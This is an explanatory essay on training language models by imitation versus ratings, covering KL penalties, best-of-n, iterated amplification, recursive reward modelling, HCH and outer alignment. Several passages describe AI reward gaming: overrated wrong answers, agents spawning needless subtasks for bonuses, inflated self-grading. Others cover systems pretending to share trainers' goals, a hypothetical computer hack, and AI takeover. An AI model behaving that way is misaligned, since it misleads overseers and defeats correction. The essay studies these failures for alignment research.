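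The value function helps assign credit to each part of an answer. It learns to predict the final rating from an unfinished answer. Suppose A begins with "Yes" and both B and C begin with "No". Before the first word, the expected rating is 6.65. After "No", it is 8.17, the average rating of B and C weighted by how common they are. If the system goes on to complete B, the word "No" gets +1.52 credit and the rest of the answer gets −0.17, because B is rated slightly lower than the average answer that starts with "No". Without a value function, every word of B gets the same credit, +1.35.

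Shah accepted the need for REINFORCE but wasn't sure why the value function was needed. Experiments five years later gave his doubt some support. Ahmadian and colleagues treated each whole answer as a single action and compared plain REINFORCE with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a value function and was then the usual algorithm for training language models on predicted ratings. REINFORCE did better by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. They attribute this to language models already concentrating their probability on a few sensible words at each step, which makes the updates less noisy than in other uses of reinforcement learning. A system that has to search the web or run code before it answers may still benefit from assigning credit to individual actions, since its early actions can greatly affect the result.

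### Staying close to the reference system

Putting all probability on C is a bad result, but even a perfect rating model would have led the system to put all of it on a single answer, B. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this collapse is a flaw even when the ratings are right. A language model that always gives one answer lacks variety and can no longer express uncertainty by spreading probability over several answers.

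The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training then maximises

average rating − β × KL, where KL is the average of log(p(X) / p_ref(X)) over the system's answers.

Here p_ref(X) is the reference system's probability for the answer, and β is the price of moving away from it. With β = 1, leaving the reference system alone earns 6.65 and pays no penalty. Always answering C earns a rating of 9 but pays log(1 / 0.05), or about 3, for a total of only 6. The best possible probabilities are

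p*(X) = p_ref(X) × e^(r(X)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. For β = 1 the example gives about 0.20, 0.52 and 0.28, which earn 7.27 after the penalty.

One can check this by subtracting β × log(p*(X) / p_ref(X)) from each answer's rating, which gives 7.27 for A, B and C. If the result were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would raise the total, so the total is at its maximum only when the results are equal.

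Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs using evidence. The reference probabilities are the prior belief, and e^(r(X)/β) acts as the strength of the evidence for each answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula holds whether the reward is a human preference or a check for correctness, though many practical algorithms only approximate it.

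*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β shrinks towards zero, the probabilities concentrate on the highest-rated answers that the reference system can give. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero however high its rating. In the example, β = 0.5 raises C's probability to 0.58, and β = 0.25 raises it to 0.92. The loop of choosing and copying behaves similarly. Ferbach and colleagues show that when users choose among a very large number of options, t rounds of this loop give the same result as a KL penalty with β = 1/t.

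| Procedure | A | B | C | Average predicted rating | Average true quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Full maximisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The penalty with β = 1 prevents the worst outcome, but the system still ends up slightly worse than the imitator. Larger values of β barely help, and the best of them gives an average quality of about 6.33. The penalty doesn't distinguish wrong ratings from right ones, so it limits every departure from the reference system, including the good one towards B.

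Best-of-n also stays fairly close to the reference system when n is small. Beirami and colleagues proved that its KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers have often reported as the actual value. For n = 4 the formula gives 0.64, while the true KL in the example is 0.46. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, while the true KL can't exceed 3.0, the KL of always giving C.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the ratings. If the rating model gave C a score of 90 instead of 9, best-of-4 would still choose it 19 percent of the time, whereas the KL formula with β = 1 would almost always choose it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a compromise that picks among the n answers at random, favouring higher ratings by an adjustable amount. This method's distance from the KL optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

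Leaving out an answer entirely also matters much more under imitation than under the penalised objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that imitation minimises a KL divergence averaged over the demonstrator's answers, while penalised training minimises one averaged over the system's answers. If the system could never give C, its imitation loss would be infinite, because the overseer gives C 5 percent of the time. Under the penalised objective with β = 1, its score would fall only from 7.27 to 6.93.

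The textbook also reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have turned to problems with checkable solutions, and that many developers now switch the penalty off. An answer like C is presumably less likely to succeed when a program compares a number with the known result.

### Whether copying and rating end at the same answer

Saunders claimed that the two forms of iterated amplification perform tasks in much the same way, and he supported this by comparing two updates. M₁ is the current system, and M₂ is the amplified overseer, which can answer "How good is answer X to Y?"

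Saunders's imitation update starts with an answer from M₁. It then draws more answers from all possible answers, replacing the current answer whenever M₂ rates a new one higher, and trains M₁ to give the last answer kept. The second update is REINFORCE with M₂'s rating as the reward and no baseline. Saunders wrote that both updates converge to the answer M₂ rates highest, given a perfect distillation algorithm and infinite computation.

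That is right for the two updates as he described them, at least in the simple case that the proof for REINFORCE covers. If M₂'s ratings are the predicted ratings in the example, both end at C. The search may get there sooner because it doesn't rely on M₁ to suggest C. With three equally likely answers to draw from, four draws plus the starting answer include C about 81 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for best-of-4. But when answers can be up to 100 characters long, nearly every random draw is gibberish, so a practical search has to take its candidates from the system.

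Shah and Wei Dai disputed the name "imitation". Shah pointed out that one could replace M₂'s rating with any reward function and get an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, a combination of random search and gradient steps. For true imitation, he would ask M₂ the original question many times, record its answers and train M₁ to reproduce them. This update doesn't use a rating. If the amplified overseer answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the system learns the same probabilities, and its average quality stays at 6.3 however long training continues.

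Saunders replied that the person being imitated may do anything, including running the search and giving its top result as their answer. A system that imitates that person also learns C. One could tell the person to search only a little, but Saunders thought this might be hard to do without making the system less capable, and noted that someone would first have to work out which limited searches are safe.

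The end points are therefore the same if the overseer always gives the answer they would rate highest, but otherwise they can differ. An overseer who gives demonstrations can decide how far to search on each question, and can stop when an answer looks suspiciously good. With search then copy or REINFORCE, the extent of the search depends on the number of samples and the length of training, and increasing either moves the system further towards C.

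Dai raised this danger in the same discussion. He argued that over a long enough training run, the system would sample an answer that M₂ overrates, and training would make that answer more and more probable. Saunders agreed and thought both updates had the problem. He hoped M₂ could check each answer more thoroughly as the number of samples grew.

Dai suggested replacing maximisation with *quantilization*, drawing at random from the best-rated fraction of the reference system's answers. In the example, the top 30 percent consists of B and C, with B five times as common, so average quality would be 7.0. But the top 5 percent is all C, so the method works only if the chosen fraction is large enough to dilute the mistakes.

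### The two updates with limited computation

Saunders expected the updates to differ in practice, and *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured how much. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, in two ways to solve artificial counting problems whose answers a program could check. The first method drew 192 answers per problem from the model before this training, then trained it on all the correct ones. The second used GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that draws a group of answers to each problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. GRPO drew fresh answers from the current model at each of its 300 steps.

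When both methods used the same problems and the same 19,200 samples, GRPO was 8.4 percentage points more accurate on an easy set and 9.2 points more accurate on a set of mixed difficulty. On a third set, limited to problems the untrained model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8 percent, while copying reached 66.9 percent, about the same as the untrained model's 67.3 percent. GRPO had more samples in that comparison, but the gaps on the other two sets suggest that the extra samples weren't the reason for its lead. Chaudhry also tuned the copying method over 27 runs but didn't tune GRPO's settings.

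Giving the copying method only the informative problems didn't help, which counts against one possible explanation, that GRPO does better because it automatically filters out uninformative problems. If all eight answers in a group are right, each answer's score equals the baseline and the update is zero. Copying doesn't filter out such problems, and on the mixed set only 595 of its 7,961 correct samples came from hard problems. Repeating the copying for three rounds, with fresh samples each time, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the third set.

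Three refreshes are few compared with GRPO's 300, so more frequent sampling might close more of the gap. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on positively rewarded samples from the current model was competitive with both GRPO and PPO. But Ahmadian and colleagues found that REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline beat training on the best-ranked answer across all their models and datasets. They used predicted human preferences instead of a correctness check, which may account for some of the difference. Chaudhry's result comes from one artificial task and one model, with three runs per setting.

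In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO improved accuracy mainly by raising the probability of correct answers the model could already find. With one random attempt per problem, the untrained model was right 42.5 percent of the time and the GRPO-trained models 70 to 77 percent. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98 and the trained models about 96. This fits the formulas, in which ratings can only move probability among answers the system already gives.

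## When the system helps to produce its own training signal

In the examples so far, the overseer's answers and ratings stayed the same while the system learned. In iterated amplification they change, because the overseer consults the current system, M. When M improves, so do the answers or ratings that train the next version of M.

### One round of copying, one round of rating

Suppose an overseer can add no more than two numbers but wants a system that adds up long lists. System M at first answers at random.

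In imitative amplification, the overseer starts by adding pairs of numbers, writing 8 as the answer to 3 + 5, for example, and M learns to imitate these answers. The overseer can then answer 3 + 5 + 2 + 7 by asking one copy of M for 3 + 5 and another for 2 + 7, and adding the results. M learns to answer 17 in one step, so the overseer can use it to add lists of eight. After ten rounds M can add 1,024 numbers, although the overseer has never added more than two at once.

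In approval-based amplification, M proposes an answer first, say 16. The overseer asks copies of M about the two halves of the list, adds the replies, and gives 16 a low rating. M then has to find 17 by trying other answers. Judging the sum took the overseer as much work as computing it, so ratings have no advantage here. They would have an advantage if M were asked which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,633, because the overseer could check an answer of 89 and 97 with one multiplication.

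Christiano described the rating version in 2014, in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*. A person, Hugh, rates the actions of a machine, Arthur, and may consult Arthur while doing so. Giving advice is also an action, so Hugh rates the advice too, again with Arthur's help. Rating every piece of advice this way would never end, but Hugh only has to rate a sample of real cases, as in the coin-flip scheme. Arthur's advice is of little use at first, but as it improves, Hugh's ratings become better informed. Christiano expected this to work because a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one that is slightly smarter.

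Mistakes can also pass from round to round. Suppose M gets 95 percent of four-number sums right. An overseer who adds eight numbers by combining two of M's sums will have two correct sums about 90 percent of the time. If M copies the overseer's answers, including the mistakes, accuracy falls to 81 percent for sixteen numbers and 66 percent for thirty-two. Training M on short lists alongside long ones can limit the damage, since any improvement on short lists also improves the later training answers for long lists.

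### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested imitative amplification on five kinds of puzzle. In each, M received a large set of facts, such as a map of a network, and answered questions about them. A short program replaced the human overseer and divided questions into subquestions.

| Puzzle | Times the researchers consulted the program |
|---|---|
| Work out a variable from a chain of 64 definitions | 6,000 |
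| Follow an item through repeated shuffles of 64 items | 7,000 |
| Add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 13 identical shuffles, for example, the program queries M for the item's position after 6. It then queries M for where an item starting from that position would be after 6 more, and looks up the effect of the last shuffle. The program could look up facts only one at a time, and these lookups were always correct.

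A real overseer's time would be expensive, so the researchers consulted the program sparingly and trained a second network to predict its decisions. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. The program answered some questions with M's help, and the researchers recorded its subquestions and final answers.
2. The second network learned to imitate those records.
3. The second network took over the program's role and answered many more questions with M's help.
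4. M learned to copy the resulting answers.

M learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a system trained directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification needed only the thousands of examples of decomposition in the table, while the directly trained system needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took about as much computation as learning from it. Producing an answer took three to ten calls to each network, and M then trained on that answer about ten times.

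M had to learn a better method than the program's, which is inefficient for all five tasks when carried out in full. For 13 shuffles, the program's method takes 13 separate lookups, as many as tracing the item one shuffle at a time. M answers in a single step, and the training doesn't force it to reason the way the program did.

The method for network distances is circular because M helps to produce its own training targets. To find the first step on the route from x to y, the program queries M for a candidate. It gets a second candidate either by querying M again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are next to x, it keeps the one that is closer to y according to M's outputs. M's candidates are useless at first, but random neighbours are sometimes good, and M learns to copy the candidates the program keeps. This is a small example of Saunders's point that an imitator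 can learn from an overseer who searches.

These experiments did not test the harder parts of the proposal. No people took part, so the results don't show whether people can divide real problems this way, or whether a network could learn the messy divisions they would make. Every puzzle had a computable answer, but amplification is meant for tasks that don't. M learned only by imitation, never from ratings. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion came up reasonably often, and moved to larger puzzles only when M reached 85 percent accuracy. The comparison system needed the same gradual increase in difficulty.

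Christiano and colleagues argue that dividing the work on real problems doesn't have to be efficient, as long as it helps at all. If ten copies of M working together do 10 percent better than one, M still has something better than itself to copy. An overseer comparing two designs for a transit system might ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks. Weighing the replies involves value judgments, which the researchers hoped M would learn along with the facts. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite their members' conflicting interests, which they don't expect copies of M to have.

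### How better answers can improve the judging

Saunders found the rating version puzzling. Suppose imitative amplification has produced a system that judges moves in an Atari game, and reinforcement learning then trains a player to choose moves that the judge rates highly. This improves the player, but it doesn't obviously improve the judge. The judge could use the player's likely next moves to look ahead, but ordinary reinforcement learning already improves moves and evaluations together in much this way, so it wasn't clear what amplification would add.

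The answer Saunders reached is that judging a move can involve a search for a good answer to some other question, and training on ratings can improve that search. The post gives a chain of four questions:

| Question | How the system learns to answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. What is a good action to take from this state? | Rating: it maximises the answer to question 2 |
| 2. How good is this action? | Copying: it imitates an amplified overseer who asks question 3 |
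| 3. What is the most useful information about the action's consequences? | Rating: it maximises the answer to question 4 |
| 4. How useful is this information? | Saunders doesn't specify |

Suppose the player in a submarine game proposes diving to rescue a swimmer. When asked question 3, the system sometimes replies that the rescue is worth 50 points and sometimes that the submarine will run out of air before it can surface. The overseer rates the usefulness of the first reply at 0.3 and the second at 0.9, so training makes the second more common. An overseer who knows about the air rates the dive at 0.1, rather than the 0.8 it might get based on the points alone. The system learns to copy the lower rating when it answers question 2, and the player learns to surface instead. The system's judgments improve even though nobody trained it on the outcome of a game.

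The chain stops at question 4. The overseer could answer it unaided, or the system could copy an overseer who asks further subquestions. Eventually the chain has to reach a judgment that the overseer can make well without help, because a mistake there affects everything above it. For instance, an overseer who thinks information is useful whenever it changes their mind would train the system to give persuasive information, whether or not it is true.

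Saunders favoured a combination of copying and rating that would treat every question as a request for the answer the overseer approves of most. The system could then learn to divide problems better than the people who first taught it. After many updates, it might also behave very differently from those people, and Saunders thought designers might want to limit how different it could become.

### Recursive reward modelling

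In the comments, Christiano mentioned that the overseer could also have a conversation with an assistant while rating, instead of asking it single questions. Shah asked whether that was recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues had proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

In this scheme, a user starts with a task they can judge unaided. They train a rating model on their feedback and use it to train a first agent, A₁. A₁ then helps the user judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the spelling, describes how the characters develop and assesses the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, and the user can train the assistant on ratings too.

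Leike and colleagues call this an instance of iterated amplification, with a learned reward in place of imitation. Unlike Saunders, who has one system answer every kind of question, they describe a series of agents with different jobs. Leike and colleagues add that these agents could share parameters or be copies of one agent.

Leike's team contrasted recursive reward modelling with imitating an expert's reasoning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask for the country's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long people store them. An imitator learns to ask the same questions, whereas an agent trained with recursive reward modelling can reach its estimate by any route, because the user judges only the result. The team expected the imitator to be easier to interpret and trust, but thought it might not be competitive, depending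 on how well the expert reasons and how much easier it is to judge a result than to produce one.

Judging an answer to a yes-or-no question is no easier than answering the question, because anyone who can reliably tell whether "yes" is right already knows the answer. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation in such cases, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one.

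The user's list of things to check must also be complete. If no assistant checks whether the plot makes sense, the agent may sacrifice the plot to do better on what they do check. The paper proposes having one agent draw up the list and another search it for omissions. It leaves open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training can dampen them. If the errors stay within bounds, one could argue by induction that the whole series is safe, because the first agent does what the user intends and each agent that does so helps to produce another that does.

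### Where the process can come to rest

One can also ask what M would look like if another round of amplification and copying changed nothing. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a person who has a few days to answer a question. They can use any ordinary tools, and also a black box J that immediately answers any question they put to it. Let R[J] stand for the answers this person gives when they can consult J. J reflects the person's *considered judgment* if

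J = R[J],

so that the person, after days of work with J's help, gives the same answers that J gives at once. Mathematicians call such a J a *fixed point* of R. For a system M that copies its amplified overseer, the condition is M = Amp(M). The rating version has a similar resting point, where M already gives whichever answer the overseer consulting M would rate highest.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, provided J can randomize its answers. If one continuously moves the points of a disc within the disc, at least one point ends up where it started, and the same holds for similar shapes in any finite number of dimensions. Here each "point" is a table with the probability of every answer to every question. The table is finite because Christiano limits questions and answers to files of at most a gigabyte.

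Some questions, such as "Will J answer no to this question?", have a fixed point only if J can answer randomly. Suppose the person asks J and then truthfully reports whether it answered no. The person's answer is always the opposite of J's, so neither a definite yes nor a definite no is a fixed point. But if J answers yes with probability p, the person answers yes with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities are equal when p is one half.

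The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach a fixed point. If J starts by answering yes with probability 0.9, perfect copying changes this to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and so on forever. Averaging each version with the previous one would bring the probability to one half and keep it there. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues similarly used a running average of M's recent versions as the assistant, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

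The theorem also does not show that the answers are good. Christiano's case for optimism starts with recursion. To decide whether white can win from some chess position, the person asks J about each position that white could move to. The person recognises checkmate without help, so correct answers spread backwards from the end of the game. The argument fails if the person forgets that games can loop. Suppose white can win from position A only by reaching position B, and can win from B only by returning to A. J can answer yes to both or no to both, and the person will confirm either pair of answers, even though the game is a draw.

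Looking for the best plan can be circular in a similar way. After finding a plan, the person can ask J for the best plan and adopt J's suggestion if it looks better. Suppose the person finds the best-looking plan unaided with probability ε, and J gives it with probability p. The person then ends up with it with probability

ε + (1 − ε) × p,

which equals p only if p = 1. Even if the person would find the plan only once in a million attempts, J always gives it at the fixed point.

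Christiano calls this approach dangerous because the best-looking plan may be persuasive without being right. In the earlier example, the overseer writes the fluent but wrong answer C 5 percent of the time and overrates it. If the overseer also asks M the same question and keeps whichever answer looks better, C makes up 96 percent of the kept answers after 64 rounds, the same as with best-of-64, even though M only copies the answers the overseer keeps.

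The worst case Christiano considers is a "virus", an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. If J always answers V, the person does too, so J is a fixed point. Christiano thinks this is unlikely because people can answer some questions without J and probably wouldn't answer those with V, and because there may be no answer with this power. It seems more plausible that misleading answers would spread through part of a network of related questions.

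One precaution is to ask J, before reading an answer, whether reading it could cause a mistake. J may answer that question wrongly too, so precautions help only if they remove errors faster than they introduce them. Christiano expects careful people could achieve this. If they couldn't, he would concentrate on sets of questions without loops, in which every chain of subquestions ends at something the person can answer alone.

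A fixed point also depends on who asks the questions. A four-year-old who could consult their own considered judgment would still play terrible chess, because they wouldn't know what to ask. Christiano thinks an adult with a few days per question would probably play perfectly, and that there is a good chance adults have crossed a similar threshold for questions in general. This is a hopeful guess, and chess is a favourable example because its rules determine who has won.

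### Choosing the training questions

A system that copies perfectly on every question would satisfy J = R[J], but a real one makes mistakes, and it matters which questions it gets wrong. *Implementing our considered judgment* first considers a simple training procedure in which a powerful predictor keeps a log of questions and answers. To answer a new question, it predicts the entry that would come next if the question were added to the log. With probability 1 percent, the machine also generates a random training question, the person answers it with J's help, and both question and answer go into the log.

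This works if the predictor is perfect, but an almost perfect one may be useless. Nearly all random files are gibberish, so the predictor could match the person on 99.999 percent of them, perhaps by predicting "this is meaningless" every time, and still get every sensible question wrong. The person may also behave oddly when a sensible question does appear, because someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a question about the methodology of science has good reason to suspect something strange is going on.

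Christiano's repair is to have the machine predict which question will come up next and train on that. A marker in the log shows what follows: 0 for a question with its answer, or 1 for a question alone. When a user asks Q₀, a training step now goes like this:

1. J answers Q₀.
2. The machine imagines a 1 at the end of the log and predicts the question that follows. This prediction is the training question, Q.
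3. The person answers Q, consulting J.
4. The machine picks at random one of the questions that J answered in steps 1 and 3, and calls it Q*.
5. With probability one half, the machine adds a 0, Q and the person's answer to the log. Otherwise it adds a 1 and Q*.

The questions marked 1 are a sample of the questions J actually has to answer, so a good predictor draws its training questions from the same distribution. If a user asks why ice floats, and the person working on that question asks J whether ice is less dense than water, the density question can appear in training, and its subquestions can appear later.

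The procedure still gives the system little practice on deep subquestions. Suppose every question leads the person to ask three more. Once the proportions stabilize, 25 percent of training questions are ones that users ask, 19 percent are subquestions of those, and 14 percent are subquestions one level further down. Only 1.4 percent come from the tenth level of subquestions, although the answers to higher-level questions may depend on them.

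Christiano and colleagues handled this in 2018 by adjusting the mix of questions by hand. If they had drawn the number of shuffles in the shuffling puzzle evenly from 2 to 63, only 3 percent of questions would have been about 2 or 3 shuffles, even though the program's method for every larger number relies on those cases. They instead drew the approximate size of the number first, which raised that share to 20 percent.

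A recent method gets its mix of questions from the system's own behaviour. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents that can hand subtasks to new copies of themselves, which can delegate in turn. Every copy's work receives a reward and becomes training data, so the agent practises the subtasks it creates. Copies deep in the tree can greatly outnumber those near the top, so the researchers gave each level the same total weight. Equal weighting raised the success rate from 75 to 89 percent in a crafting game modelled on Minecraft. In a longer run trained only on medium-difficulty tasks, the agent solved 88 percent of hard tasks, compared with 20 percent for an agent that couldn't delegate.

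A system that sets its own subtasks can choose easy ones. When Gandhi and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for each subtask that a copy of it completed, the agent launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary work, and its success rate eventually collapsed. A bonus for the share of subtasks completed avoided this.

These rewards came from a program that checked results or from a separate language model, so the agent never judged its own work. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the agent write and apply the marking criteria for its copies' subtasks. Because a network that both solves and grades tasks could learn to inflate its scores, they used externally verified outcomes to train the agent to write the criteria. In a text game that requires several agents to coordinate, this training raised the success rate from 51 to 60 percent.

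## What each method would produce if training were perfect

No real system copies its overseer or maximises ratings perfectly. But by imagining one that does, we can separate problems with the training target itself from problems caused by failing to reach it.

### Two trees

H is the overseer and M₀ is the untrained system. After one round of perfect copying, the trained system M₁ answers as H would with M₀'s help. After two rounds, M₂ answers as H would with M₁'s help, and M₁ behaves like a second H who can consult M₀. Each round adds another layer of people above M₀. If the questions get simpler on the way down, people at some level can answer without help, and M₀ no longer affects the answers.

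With unlimited rounds, the result is a fixed point, M = Amp(M), called *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a person called Hugh in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

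Such a tree works only if people divide the questions, because nobody ever answers a question that every Hugh passes on unchanged. As in the chess example, when questions lead back to themselves, several sets of answers can satisfy the definition. Christiano said that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

In approval-based amplification, M₁ gives the answer that H would rate highest with M₀'s help, and M₂ gives the answer that H would rate highest with M₁'s help. Because M₁ picks the highest-scoring answer instead of standing in for a person, models remain in the tree however many rounds one adds. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger drew both limits as trees in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020).

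Take the question "Should our town replace its ferry with a bridge?" The first two levels of HCH look like this:

- A person asks one copy of themselves what a bridge would cost and another how many people would use it, then writes an answer based on the replies.
  - The first copy asks further copies about steel prices and wages, then writes a cost estimate.
  - The second copy asks further copies about ferry traffic and population growth, then writes a forecast.

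In the approval tree, each level has a model and a person:

- A model gives the answer that the person below it would rate highest.
  - That person asks older models about the cost and the number of users, then rates the answer in light of their replies.
    - Each older model gives the reply that the person below it would rate highest.
      - That person consults still older models, for instance about steel prices, then rates the reply.

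In HCH, people write all the answers. In the approval tree, models write all the answers, while people ask questions and give ratings.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of Christiano's essay, calls the approval tree "totally different" from a single model that gives whatever answer HCH would rate highest. Christiano thought that maximising HCH's own rating was much more likely to produce good actions, but ordinary training can't do this because nobody can collect ratings from an endless tree of people. Hubinger later suggested approximating it by training one system to imitate HCH and then training another to maximise the imitator's ratings.

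Whether the approval tree gives good answers depends on its lower levels. Answer C from earlier is fluent but wrong, and the overseer rates it 9 out of 10. If the overseer first asks the model below whether C contains a mistake, and that model points it out, C's rating drops to 2 and the top model switches to B, which is correct and thorough. But the lower model gives the reply that its own rater likes best. If that rater prefers a confident defence of C to a fussy correction, C's rating stays at 9.

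### Hubinger's case for imitation

Hubinger argued that imitation is the safer target. The argument runs as follows:

1. A loss is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model with the lowest possible loss is trying to do what we want.
2. We know the optimum of imitative amplification, because it is HCH.
3. HCH consists entirely of people, whom designers can choose and instruct. If the designers can get them to follow rules such as not carrying out arbitrary computer programs step by step, there is a strong case that HCH is trying to do what we want.
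4. The optimum of approval-based amplification contains many models, each maximising the approval of a different part of the tree, and we don't know how they would behave.
5. A model can game human approval, and perfect training favours gaming whenever it raises the rating.

Imitation has the stronger claim to being outer aligned at optimum, which means that every model with the lowest possible loss is trying to do what humans want. The definition covers every such model because training could end at any of them. It requires only that the model try, so it allows for honest mistakes. HCH, the tree of humans consulting one another that perfect imitation would reproduce, may get a question wrong because nobody in the tree knows enough.

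Real training never reaches the optimum, and the second premise requires unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Hubinger thought the optimum mattered anyway because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. A loss that produces well-behaved systems today may produce bad ones when stronger training pushes it lower. If only well-meaning systems can reach the lowest loss, this failure cannot occur at the optimum, though a system could still go wrong before reaching it, for instance by pretending to share its trainers' goals.

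One commenter objected that no loss function could meet the definition. For any system with the lowest loss, one can imagine another that hacks its computer and then gives the same answers, so its loss is equally low. Hubinger replied that a system's outputs should include every channel through which it can affect anything. The hack then counts as an output, and HCH wouldn't have produced it.

The fourth and fifth premises give reasons to distrust the approval tree, but they don't prove it is bad. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a condition that would rule out misaligned outputs: the overseers know everything the system knew when it produced an output, and always endorse outputs correctly. In its example, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages. DeepMind plans to have the system help explain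 its reasons. In an approval tree, those explanations would come from models that also seek approval, so Hubinger's worry applies to them too.

### Getting HCH out of ratings

Hubinger also considered a way to make ratings lead to HCH. The overseer writes an answer before seeing the system's, then rates how close the two are. To maximise this rating, the system has to give the answer the overseer would have given.

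Hubinger doubted that this would prevent gaming, because the overseer still reads the system's answer, and reading it could change how they think about the rating. Suppose the overseer has written that the town should keep its ferry. If the system then makes a brilliant case for a bridge and adds that this is what the overseer really meant, the overseer may come to believe it.

Training on ratings may not produce HCH even if the overseer can't be swayed. Suppose the overseer rates an answer 1 if it matches their own and 0 otherwise, and writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Always answering A gets an average rating of 0.70, while reproducing the overseer's mixture gets only 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05², or about 0.56. The system therefore learns to give only the most common answer. The overseer also has to write a full answer to every question they rate, which gives up the main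 practical advantage of ratings.

### People who search

Saunders replied, as he had about the two training updates, that the people being copied may themselves search for the answer with the highest approval. He argued that, without further restrictions, imitative and approval-based amplification therefore belong to the same class.

Suppose someone at the top of HCH wants the ten-character answer that people would rate highest, using 26 letters and the space. They ask 27 copies of themselves, giving each a different first character. Each copy asks 27 more, adding a second character. After ten levels, about 200 trillion people each hold one complete string. They rate their strings, and everyone above them passes up the highest-rated one they receive. Each person only has to add a character, rate a string or compare ratings, but the person at the top gets the same string that an approval-maximising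 model would give.

Hubinger's third premise has to exclude this through instructions, so Saunders's doubt that the search can be limited without making the system less capable applies again. Designers could restrict approval-based amplification too. A program could limit answers to a safe class, such as direct quotations from human writing, and a sceptical judge could quickly reject anything they didn't understand.

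Saunders agreed that imitation is more likely to be safe by default when people can divide a problem into parts and solve it without search. He would use imitation as much as possible and ratings only where necessary. But he worried that many problems might need search, including finding better ways to divide questions than the people in the tree already use.

### How capable, and how many people

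Wei Dai pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if it doesn't have to be useful, since its members could be instructed to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH safe therefore means little without specifying a level of ability. Hubinger accepted this and revised the claim to say that a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other systems than to be unsafe. He preferred to discuss HCH for particular people rather than for a particular level of ability, because nobody knows what strange arrangements might be needed to reach that level.

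Dai also asked how much each person in the tree would get to read, since a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might spread from person to person like Christiano's "virus" answer. One defence is to show each person only tiny pieces of text. But then it isn't clear how the tree could do complex work without running arbitrary programs, which Hubinger's instructions forbid. Hubinger doubted that the restricted version could do much, so he preferred to let people read more, which leaves the danger from corrupting text in place.

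Another commenter questioned whether a tree made of safe people would itself be safe. Societies consist only of people, yet they often do things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. A bank can fail because each customer sensibly withdraws their savings, though none wants it to fail. In HCH, if people at each level shorten the replies they receive, "safe unless the river floods" could reach the top as "safe". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of these schemes, thought that sufficiently complicated uses of a simulated person would break even a perfect copy, but he expected HCH to fail long before that.

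These objections mainly weaken the third premise. People are more familiar than approval-maximising models, so HCH is still easier to reason about than the approval tree. But knowing how individuals behave is little help in predicting how trillions of them would behave together.

### Whether copying people is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a more general argument for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a system that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person. They conclude that predicting such a catastrophe requires an unusually careful argument.

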